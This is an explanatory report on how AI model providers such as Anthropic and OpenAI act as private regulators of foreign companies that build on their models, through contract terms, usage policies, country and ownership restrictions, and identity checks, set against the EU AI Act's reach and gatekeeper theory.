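# AI model providers as regulators of the companies abroad that build on their models

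## The AI supply chain and the limits of national law

*Model providers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run large AI models in data centres and sell access to them over the internet. *Deployers* are businesses that build products or services on those models, such as tutoring apps, customer-service chatbots, legal research tools and talking toys. A model provider and a deployer may be in different countries, and the people who use the product may live in a third.

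The third country's laws may well cover the product, but the company selling it may have no office, staff or bank account within reach of that country's authorities. The model provider does have leverage over the company. It sets the terms of the contract, can ask who the customer is and what the product does, and can cut off access to the model, without which the product stops working. A private firm thus has some of the tools of a regulator. How much those tools can achieve depends first on what each company along the chain can see and whom it has a contract with.

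### One request, from a toy to a model and back

Suppose a child in France asks a talking toy a question. The company that designed and sells the toy is in Turkey, and the model runs in the United States. (The Kumma teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, was a real product of this type.)

The toy records the child's voice and sends the recording to the toy company's servers. At this link the toy company can see nearly everything, including the recording, the parent's account, the toy's internet address and earlier conversations. The parent has a contract with the shop that sold the toy, and another with the toy company if setting up the toy meant accepting its terms, but the child has no contract with anyone.

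The toy company's software turns the speech into text and adds it to a longer message. The message begins with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the deployer writes and the user normally never sees, such as to play a friendly bear, keep answers short and avoid certain subjects. The software sends the message, along with a secret key that identifies the toy company's account, through an *API* (application programming interface), the connection a deployer's software uses to send requests to a model and get answers. The contract at this link is between the toy company and the model provider. The provider's systems receive the text, the key, the timing and volume of requests, and the address of the toy company's server. They receive the child's account details only if the toy company sends them, and the message need not reveal that the speaker is six years old or lives in France.

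Often another business stands between the model provider and the toy company. A cloud platform may offer the model alongside its own services. The platform then handles the toy company's contract and billing, and how much the model provider sees depends on its agreement with the platform. A *reseller* passes on access to a model it did not make, with or without the provider's permission. If a reseller pools many customers' requests under its own key, the model provider sees one busy account and may never learn that the toy company exists.

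The answer comes back along the same links. The toy company can check or alter the text before its software turns it into speech, so only the toy company can know what the child heard.

Each firm therefore knows little about the chain beyond its neighbours. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing. If the product then treats some group of people unfairly, no single firm can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another firm's, or a combination of the two. A deployer also cannot probe a rented model the way it would probe its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that a deployer that has to explain a prediction must build its explanation from the ones its suppliers give it, and that the result can become less reliable with each step.

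*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk does not reach firms further down the supply chain. Firms may keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The firm that created the risk may be unaware of it, or the risk may arise only when several firms' components are combined, and so first appear in use. The third case is probably the hardest for a model provider to deal with. A model that behaves acceptably in general conversation may still produce something unsuitable for a six-year-old when combined with a harmless-looking system prompt, and a review of either one alone would miss the problem.

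Companies closer to the origin of a chain are *upstream* and those closer to the user are *downstream*. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart who supplies whom. They started with 36 large model providers, used software to collect more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In their account, an upstream organisation has influence over all its "descendants", the organisations and users that depend on it directly or through others. Where few suppliers control an input, the network has a chokepoint, and a failure or refusal there spreads downstream. The map is less informative about small deployers abroad because its coverage is densest around the big providers and its sources are news stories, press releases and company blogs, which leave out private deals.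 It would probably omit a toy company with an API key and no press coverage.

### Deployers, providers and what counts as offshore

The European Union's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, defines "deployer" more narrowly than the industry does, as someone who *uses* an AI system in a professional capacity. A company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name is a "provider" of that system. The Turkish toy company is therefore a deployer in industry usage but a provider under the Act. The American company is also a provider under the Act, in its case of a general-purpose AI model. The Act's deployer would be, say, a French nursery that buys the toy for its playroom. A firm that builds on a model may be badly mistaken if it assumes that it has only the light duties of a deployer.

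*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company also becomes a provider under the Act if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system. High-risk systems are those with listed uses, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, and those that serve as safety components in certain products. The earlier provider is then no longer considered the provider of that particular system. A model provider still keeps its separate duties under the Act for the model itself (*The Law of Stop*, 2026).

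An *offshore deployer* is a deployer based outside the country whose people use its product or are harmed by it, so that country's authorities can hardly reach it. A deployer is offshore only in relation to a particular country. The toy company is offshore to the French authorities but domestic to the Turkish ones, who may have no particular reason to worry about children in France. The American model provider is also foreign to France, but it differs from the toy company mostly in size. A large provider tends to have subsidiaries, customers and revenue in many countries, and therefore has something to lose in them.

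### What applies on paper

Whether a law governs an offshore deployer depends on three questions that are easily confused: whether the law's terms cover the firm, whether an authority can find the firm, and whether that authority can enforce a penalty.

On paper, the AI Act applies to many companies outside the EU. *Article 2* covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, and providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to *Recital 22*, this second rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a European firm could send data to a contractor abroad, have a high-risk system process it, and use the results in the EU without the system entering the EU market.

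*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, covers output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the wording in Article 2 is only "used". The difference could decide whether the Act applies to a deployer that never targeted Europe. If the toy company sells only in Turkey and a family takes a toy to Lyon, the company may fall under the article's wording but would not fall under the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let them override the text, so they may well adopt the wider reading.

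The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

A law that covers a firm may impose few duties on it for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing the heaviest duties and adding new bans. The main dates for a company selling an AI product into the EU are now as follows.

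| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems (recruitment, education, essential services and others) | 2 December 2027 |
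| High-risk duties, AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover products built to make such images. A seller also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. This puts pressure on any firm that builds an image app on a rented model.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An offshore company that starts selling a recruitment tool to European employers in 2026 could therefore keep selling it well past December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) attributes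 the delay to the high-risk dates to standards and guidelines that are still in preparation.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the seller of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it will have to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amended Act allows fines for failing to do so. Most products are not high-risk, and for these the contract between the deployer and the model provider still largely governs their relationship.

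The United States puts far fewer general duties on deployers. It has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, thought a regime driven by state laws was the most likely outcome. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, counted more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, but these deal with particular subjects such as deepfakes or discrimination in hiring. Colorado's broader law on high-risk systems, enacted in May 2024, had not taken effect when they wrote in March 2026. Consumer protection and product liability law apply to AI products as they do to any others, but in many states AI statutes may require little of a foreign deployer selling to Americans.

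Some of this is deliberate. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law for the most advanced AI should target the large companies that develop it, which they number at five to ten in the United States, rather than particular models or uses. They object to use-based rules partly because they think compliance costs deter businesses from adopting AI at all. A law that applies only above a certain level of research spending would not cover a toy company, so the model provider would be the only regulated firm in the chain.

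### Finding the firm and collecting the fine

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that enforcing a law ordinarily requires an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction whom a court can compel to pay. The EU's answer for foreign companies is the *authorised representative*, a person or firm inside the Union that acts for the company and that authorities can write to. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* says that foreign suppliers must appoint one, but the Act places this duty only on foreign providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models. A foreign company whose chatbot or toy is not high-risk does not have to appoint a representative.

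The Act's rule on representatives for high-risk systems will now not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, the foreign firm has to appoint the representative itself. A company that intends to comply will do so, which helps authorities deal with honest businesses that make mistakes, but one that hides behind a website and changing company names will not. Physical goods are somewhat easier to regulate, because a toy passes through an importer or a shop, and the Act covers importers and distributors. An app that a user opens in a browser may have no importer or distributor.

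Collecting a penalty is even harder. Courts generally do not enforce another state's administrative fines unless a treaty or statute requires it, so a fine on a company with no assets in Europe may never be collected. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, considerable new powers, including inspections and daily penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of a firm's average daily turnover. These are the strongest public enforcement powers, but they apply to the companies that were already easiest to find, because they cover AI systems that a model provider builds on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for small foreign companies that build on someone else's model.

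How much this matters depends on the country. Few large companies want to lose the EU market. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes countries in the Global South that host none of the computing, hold none of the documentation and make up a small part of a provider's sales. It observes that when the documentation is in one country, the training process in a second and the affected children in a third, each company can truthfully pass the obligation to another, and the authorities may have nobody to address. A country in that position could gain the most from a model provider's private checks, but it has the least say over how the provider carries them out.

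### Gatekeepers

When the law cannot reach a wrongdoer, it can regulate someone the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), the classic analysis, defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. For example, an accountant who refuses to certify false accounts can stop a fraud that depends on the certificate, without having to catch or report anyone.

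Curl and Rozenshtein make a related case for AI. They see most value in acting against foreign adversaries and anonymous actors through chips and cloud computing, because a few companies control what everyone needs. Access to a model that only its maker runs offers similar but weaker leverage, since a deployer can choose among more models than there are makers of advanced chips. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that controls far up the chain are blunt, because the supplier knows little about the context in which a harm occurs. They also warn that where new suppliers can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the established ones may shift business to less scrupulous competitors. But they note that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. This favours providers, since one that spots violations reliably might achieve more than a regulator that seldom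 imposes its large fines.

Kraakman thought gatekeepers were worth using only when four conditions were met. Evidence can show whether each one holds for model providers.

1. **Do direct penalties fail?** Gatekeeping is for serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. For offshore deployers the answer will vary a good deal. A company with a European subsidiary and a brand to protect is within ordinary reach, and an anonymous seller of an image app is not.
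2. **Are the provider's own incentives insufficient?** Model providers have commercial reasons to refuse some customers, such as bad publicity and lawsuits. They also earn money from every request. If they would refuse the right customers anyway, a legal duty adds only cost. What their terms demand, and whether they act before a journalist or campaigner complains, are the evidence to look for.
3. **Can the provider stop the wrong, whatever alternatives the deployer has?** Losing one supplier ends the misconduct only if the deployer cannot carry on with a rival's model, a reseller's account or an *open-weight model*, one whose files anyone can download and run without its maker's further consent. A refusal that costs the deployer an afternoon's reprogramming is a weak sanction.
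4. **Can the law induce the provider to do this at reasonable cost?** The cost includes identity checks and monitoring staff. It also includes the lawful businesses that a provider cuts off by mistake, and the loss of privacy for users when the provider examines what they write.

The conditions depend on each other. Detecting every violation achieves little if customers can leave freely, and even a monopoly provider will achieve little without a reason to look for violations. Kraakman was writing about duties that the state imposes, whereas much of what model providers do to their customers rests on contract and the providers' own choice. His second condition therefore matters more for model providers than for auditors, because a company can stop doing what it does voluntarily.

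### Intermediaries between the state and the deployer

Kraakman analyses when to enlist a private party, but has less to say about what that party becomes once it routinely applies rules to others. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) provides terms for describing this. It treats regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator that adopts the rules, a target whose behaviour the rules are meant to change, and an intermediary that acts with the regulator, openly or tacitly, to affect the target. One of its examples, food imports to the United States, crosses borders much as AI services do. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors for these imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do the monitoring.

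Regulators use intermediaries for capacities they lack, and the article names four: operational capacity (above all, access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. A model provider is likely to be stronger on some of these than on others. It has excellent access because it continually receives the deployer's requests. It knows its own model better than any ministry does, though it may know very little about, for example, French rules on toys. Its independence is doubtful because the deployer is a paying customer, and so is its legitimacy, because the people the rules protect had no part in choosing it.

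Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal see a recurrent weakness in inspections paid for by the inspected firms, because an inspector may become too accommodating if those firms can go to another one. They cite the 2012 fire at a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified. An auditor sells its approval, whereas a model provider sells the service itself and can lose far more than an audit fee by tolerating a scandal. But the provider faces the same pressure to be lenient, because deployers can switch to a competitor.

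A provider's role also depends on whose rule it enforces. When a government bans a practice and the provider cuts off deployers that engage in it, the provider is an intermediary in the strict sense. If the provider instead enforces a prohibition that it wrote for its own reasons, it makes the rule, checks compliance and judges violations, with no public regulator to correct the rule or hear a complaint. Intermediaries can move towards this second role as they interpret and adapt other people's rules, and the article calls an intermediary that does so a secondary regulator.

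The three-party model also widens the idea of *capture*, the domination of one participant in regulation by another. Usually the term describes an industry that dominates its regulator. In the three-party model, a large deployer might also get lenient treatment from a provider that depends on its spending, providers might steer governments towards rules that suit their own products, or a government might pressure a provider until it no longer exercises its own judgement. Each of these would show in how providers behave, for instance in whether large and small customers lose access for the same conduct and whether a provider ever refuses a government's request.

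## What providers' terms demand of deployers

A deployer that opens an account with a model provider accepts several documents at once. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern use of its API, incorporate several others, including a policy on supported countries, terms for particular services, an addendum on data processing and the *usage policy*, which sets out what customers may not do with the models.

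If the Turkish toy company built on Anthropic's model, it would contract with Anthropic's American company under Californian law, and any dispute they couldn't settle themselves would go to an arbitrator in San Francisco. A French toy company would contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin. Both contracts require the customer to comply with all laws that apply to its use of the service. If the EU AI Act covers the Turkish company's toy, breaching the Act could therefore also breach the company's Californian contract. Only Anthropic could act on the breach of contract, because neither the French child nor a French authority is a party.

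Arbitration might also let a provider collect money from an offshore deployer where a foreign regulator's fine would go unpaid, because courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Cutting off the deployer's access is much quicker, though.

### Bans and conditions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three sets of rules. The first applies to every customer and bans, among other things, weapons development, malware, child sexual abuse material, tracking people without their consent and networks of fake accounts. Some of this conduct is a crime almost everywhere, but the policy also bans uses that are lawful in many countries, such as writing sexually explicit fiction or helping the police decide whom to investigate.

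The second set allows certain uses on conditions, including recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, such as law, medicine, credit, housing, employment and education. If a deployer sells a tool that ranks job applicants, a qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before an employer acts on it, and the applicants must receive a clear notice that AI produced the ranking. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review where the law permits. If a machine acts on a model's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model.

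These conditions overlap with the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. A recruitment firm abroad that builds on Anthropic's model already has a contractual duty to arrange human review, while the equivalent legal duty is a year away. But the Act will also require risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, none of which Anthropic demands.

The third set contains extra rules for particular products. A consumer chatbot must disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The deployer does not have to name Anthropic or the model, so a parent who wants to complain to the model provider may not know which company that is.

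### How much the policies differ

Two studies have compared policies across the industry. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers were American, and twelve released their main models' files openly. Klyman went through each policy line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which policies included each one. False information and harassment were the most common, at 26 policies each. Harm to children appeared in 21 policies, and weapons and surveillance in only seven each. Anthropic's policy had 69 prohibitions, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, and that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14.

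Klyman counted a prohibition only where the wording was nearly identical to the category, so the totals measure how detailed a policy is more than how much it forbids. Nine policies did not expressly mention harm to children, for example, but a general ban on illegal content would cover child sexual abuse material. The detail still matters to deployers because specific rules are easier to plan for than general ones.

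Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared terms collected in November 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese provider DeepSeek. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which they considered the most comprehensive, and looked for counterparts in the other four sets. Only four of their fifteen general categories appeared in all five: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the provider's platform. The table shows how many categories each provider covered and what the researchers found on children and on important decisions about people.

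| Provider | Categories covered, out of 15 | Child protection | High-stakes decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15 | Extensive; a child is anyone under 18, in every country | Human review and disclosure |
| OpenAI | 13 | Extensive; minimum age of 13 for its services | Human review |
| Google | 10 | Brief and general | Some requirements |
| DeepSeek | 8 | Brief; refers to 18 or the national minimum age | No specific requirements |
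| xAI | 7 | Brief and general | One clause |

The counts are somewhat biased in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI, because the categories came from those two companies' terms. They also do not measure what happens in practice. All five providers prohibited harm to children, yet Davidson and colleagues cite at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children that users made with xAI's Grok in the weeks after 25 December 2025.

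Governments have left most of the content of these terms to the providers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but, as Klyman points out, it does not require them to ban any particular use or to enforce the bans they have. China goes further, and since 2023 has required providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or withdrawing the service. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address, including subversion of state power. A Chinese provider that enforces those rules acts as an intermediary for the state, whereas an American one mostly enforces rules it wrote itself. Even so, DeepSeek's terms covered about half as many categories as Anthropic's.

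### Products for children

Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, but it allows other businesses to build products for children on the same models. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* argues that the developer is best placed to deal with the risks because it controls the product's design, its users and the content that flows through it. This argument has some merit, since in the toy example only the toy company hears the child's voice and holds the parent's account. But the arrangement also lets the provider earn money from children's products while leaving the age checks to another company, which may be beyond the reach of any authority in the child's country.

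In separate guidelines, Anthropic suggests that organisations serving minors adopt measures such as age verification, content filtering, monitoring, and educational material for young users. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, though it warns that such measures are not infallible. The organisations must comply with child-safety and privacy laws, should state publicly that they do, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI system.

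How binding these rules are depends on the document. According to the usage policy, products for minors "must comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines mostly use "should" and call the safeguards "recommendations". If a deployer has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic "may ask" it to adopt them, and the deployer may lose its account if it doesn't. Anthropic also promises periodic audits. A toy company without age checks could probably sell for some time without hearing from Anthropic, unless an audit reached it or enough of its customers' messages were flagged.

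OpenAI's terms were about as detailed in November 2025. According to Davidson and colleagues, they banned grooming, sexual imagery, dangerous challenges and shaming minors for their appearance. These rules concern what a product does to a child, so a product for young children can comply with them. A six-year-old is too young to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's own chatbot, but the Kumma bear ran on an OpenAI model. Google, xAI and DeepSeek had only short, general clauses on child protection, which would give a toy maker little guidance.

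### Responsibility for the deployer's users

The people who use a deployer's product usually have no contract with the model provider, so providers use *flow-down clauses*, which require a deployer to make its users follow the provider's rules.

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits text to its models, including the users of other companies' products. A customer that builds such a product may use the service only in compliance with the terms, as may its users, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. It must also warn its users that factual statements in the model's answers may be false. If a user breaks the rules, Anthropic may suspend the customer. If a third party sues Anthropic over that user's breach, the customer must defend the claim and pay what a court awards, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct.

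The deployer thus has to regulate its own users, with terms that match the provider's and some way of noticing breaches. Knack, a software company, publishes a list of the outside policies that apply to its AI features. Its AI support tool alone is subject to nine documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Intercom. Few users are likely to read all nine, and the policies do not all ban the same things. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic's and Google's terms had a category for sexually explicit content, but OpenAI's did not. A deployer that switches between models would be safest applying the strictest rule throughout, so one provider's rule can end up governing people who are using another provider's model.

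According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), from 20 November 2026 OpenAI reviews outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, such as *model routers* (services that pass each request to one of several models). These platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This resembles licensing more than an ordinary flow-down clause does, because the review comes before any breach. Since it covers platforms that pass on direct access to a model, a talking toy would presumably fall outside it.

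Davidson and colleagues used fifteen categories in their comparison, but none covers a deployer's responsibility for its users, so the comparison cannot show whether Google, xAI and DeepSeek are stricter or laxer about this.

### Clauses that protect the provider

Much of a provider's contract has nothing to do with preventing harm to the public. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic supplies its models "as is", with no warranty that the answers are accurate or that the service will keep running. The customer must judge whether an answer suits its product. Each side's liability is generally limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes lost profits. The limit does not apply to the duty to defend the other side against third-party claims.

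Suppose the toy company pays Anthropic $20,000 a year. If a fault in the model forces the company to recall its toys, it can claim at most $20,000 from Anthropic, however much the recall costs. If one of its users breaks the usage policy and the victim sues Anthropic, the toy company's liability has no limit. In return, Anthropic must cover some claims against the toy company without limit, mainly claims that proper paid use of its models infringed somebody's intellectual property. These terms bind only the two companies, so an injured child's family can still sue either of them under whatever law applies.

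Anthropic also forbids customers from building a competing product or service with its models. That includes training a competing model, and the usage policy bans using the model's answers to train any AI model without permission. Training one model on another's answers, known as *distillation*, can transfer much of an expensive model's ability cheaply. The ban on competing products is harder to apply, because providers keep entering their customers' markets. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. On a literal reading, a deployer that already sold a medical assistant could have become a competitor without changing anything. Klyman found that other developers also used their policies to keep out competitors, a practice open to misuse.

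Finally, the provider can rewrite the rules. Anthropic may change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, or at once if the law has changed, though not retroactively, and it promises to email customers about updates. It announced its latest usage policy on 8 October 2026, and the policy took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. After seeing state media outlets and commercial firms use its model to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, the company gathered its scattered rules on such campaigns into one section. It also tightened the requirements for machines that act physically. Few legislatures could respond to new evidence in five weeks, but a legislature normally has to publish a draft and debate it, while a deployer that dislikes a provider's new terms can only leave or, if it is large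 enough, negotiate.

### Supported countries

Providers also decide where their models may be used. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, and anywhere else is unsupported. It does not publish a list of excluded places or explain in that document why each is excluded. It may block or suspend an account for using the API in an unsupported place or for offering access to it there. Anthropic likewise prohibits customers from giving anyone, including their own users, access that breaks its regional policy.

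A provider's list of supported countries limits where a deployer can sell. A Turkish firm with customers in an unsupported country breaches the contract even though Turkey is supported and the sale is legal in both countries.

Providers' regional lists are separate from *export controls*, which are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to obey US sanctions and export law in another clause. A regional list can therefore exclude a country even if US law doesn't require the provider to do so.

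### Anthropic's ownership rule

A list of countries is easy to evade if it applies only to the customer's place of incorporation. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, which then applies as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that this was happening and barred organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

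Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary may find this hard to resist. It also argued that subsidiaries might use distillation to help their parents develop rival models. The rule therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as what it sees as a public purpose. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, but thought its immediate commercial effect might be modest.

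The rule is harder to apply when ownership is indirect. Suppose a company headquartered in China owns 70 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm. The Chinese company's stake in the Singapore firm can be worked out in two ways.

- **Multiply the stakes.** The Chinese company's share of the Singapore firm is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42 per cent. That is below the threshold.
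- **Follow control up the chain.** With 70 per cent of the votes, the Chinese company can normally choose the holding company's directors. The holding company, with 60 per cent, can normally choose the Singapore firm's directors. The Chinese company therefore controls the Singapore firm.

Anthropic's wording supports the second reading. The general test is control, and the 50 per cent figure follows the word "includes", so it is one example of control rather than the definition. The Singapore firm is barred even if its indirect ownership is only 42 per cent. The text is hard to reconcile with the argument that the figure would be pointless unless smaller stakes were allowed. The version in force since November 2026 weakens that argument further because it covers a majority stake *or* control, as EconoTimes reports. It also counts stakes that people hold, whereas the 2025 announcement mentioned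 only companies.

Multiplying ownership shares can still produce a ban where following majorities does not. If the Chinese company owned 30 per cent of the Singapore firm directly, and 49 per cent of a holding company that owned another 60 per cent, it would have no majority at either level. Its combined share would be 30 + (0.49 × 60) = 59.4 per cent, which is arguably more than half "directly or indirectly". A cautious firm would have to pass both calculations, and even then it could not be sure, because control can also come from vetoes, loans or special voting rights, and the 2025 announcement does not define "control".

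This private rule has wide reach abroad. The Singapore firm loses access because of who owns its parent, even though it may have broken no law in Singapore or the United States and may serve only Singaporeans. Knowledge of the rule has spread unevenly. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) describes the November 2026 update as tightening access for organisations under Russian control, including those that use cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that the rule had been in place since the previous year. Some companies kept their access despite the rule.

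The US government has a rule that looks similar. In September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export restrictions on certain listed companies to affiliates at least 50 per cent owned by those companies. That November, it suspended this *affiliates rule* for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

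The government's rule is narrower in that it covers only affiliates of companies on particular government lists, while Anthropic's covers companies controlled by anyone in an unsupported country. If the Chinese owner in the example is an ordinary retailer on no list, the affiliates rule would not apply to the Singapore firm even if it were in force, but Anthropic's rule would still exclude the firm. The ownership thresholds also differ slightly. The government's rule would cover a joint venture in which a listed company holds exactly half, but Anthropic's threshold is more than 50 per cent, so its rule would bar the venture only if that partner had control. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List can also apply for removal, which the Bureau estimates takes 15 hours of paperwork. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such procedure for companies excluded because of their owners.

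## Checking who the customer is

Anthropic's ownership rule works only if Anthropic can find out who owns a customer. Cutting off an abusive deployer achieves little if the same people can open a new account the next day. Banks have faced both problems for decades, and the law requires them to make *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the service. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, has outlined how AI companies could do the same. It knew of no such scheme at the time.

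When the Turkish toy company opens a bank account, the bank asks for its legal name, address and registration number and checks them against official records and the directors' passports. It also identifies the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US rules generally set the threshold at 25 per cent of the shares and also require the name of one person who runs the company. The bank then rates the risk. A toy maker paid by European shops is probably low-risk, but large sums from unrelated firms in tax havens would raise the rating. The bank watches for payments that don't fit the business and updates its file when the owners change. If it suspects a crime, it must tell the authorities, usually without telling the customer.

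### Names and documents

A developer can often open an account with a model provider using only an email address and a credit card. The card gives some indirect assurance, because the bank that issued it has presumably checked the cardholder, but the provider can't see the bank's file. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI vendors can apply to running models, found that all four vendors it examined, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, tied requests to an authenticated account. The survey distinguishes this from full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An authenticated account can show that two requests came from the same customer, but not who owns that customer.

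OpenAI checks some customers more closely. In April 2025 it introduced a status called Verified Organization, which developers needed to use some of its most advanced models. A person had to show a government ID from a supported country and could use it to verify only one organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025). OpenAI has since replaced the 90-day rule. Under its *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to a block. This makes it harder for one person to get verified accounts for several shell companies, but it could also inconvenience an honest consultant who manages accounts for several clients.

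OpenAI may now ask for business verification, identity verification or both. For a business, it can request the legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and information about the company's activities or intended use of the models. It may compare these with official records and screen the company for risk. For a person, it requires an original physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Banks run similar checks, but OpenAI requests them only for certain products, features, models or programmes. A customer that fails can keep the access it already has, so a failed check might not affect the toy company's bear if it runs on an ordinary model.

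Anthropic's checks focus on people. Its *Identity verification on Claude* (June 2026 version) says that a user may have to show a photo ID and take a live selfie when using certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) describes the policy as applying to certain consumer uses. The process on Anthropic's page does not require company documents, so it cannot verify a toy company as a business. A passport can show that the user is a particular Turkish citizen, but not who owns the company, and a driving licence usually doesn't even show the holder's nationality.

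### Owners, risk and later changes

Providers differ most from banks in how they check ownership. OpenAI's list of business information does not include owners' names, and an ID and a selfie do not show who owns an Anthropic customer. To enforce its ownership rule reliably, Anthropic would need shareholder records for each holding company in the chain, including companies in countries where such records are private. A bank can refuse to open an account until the customer supplies these records. A provider could also refuse service until it has them, but many customers with nothing to hide would go to a competitor instead.

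To rate a customer's risk, a provider needs to know what the customer intends to do. BlueDot suggests that providers ask customers for their intended use and for evidence that they are using high-risk capabilities responsibly, then build a profile for judging what would be suspicious. For example, if a company says it is building accounting software but its system prompt tells the model to play a friendly bear, the provider has a reason to look more closely. The same prompt might attract no attention without the company's original answer, so the answer can be useful even though the provider can't verify it at first.

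Providers do have something comparable to a bank's transaction records. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded. Google's cloud service has a standard monitoring tier of 90 days. These logs can show a change in how a customer uses a model, but not a change in who owns the customer. A Singapore firm could pass an ownership check in January, sell itself to a company in an unsupported country in March, and send the same kinds of requests throughout. Somebody would have to check the owners again, or the customer would have to report the sale.

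### Duties to report

US banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial crime unit. BlueDot proposes that AI companies similarly report suspicious activity to law enforcement, but model providers have no general legal duty to do so.

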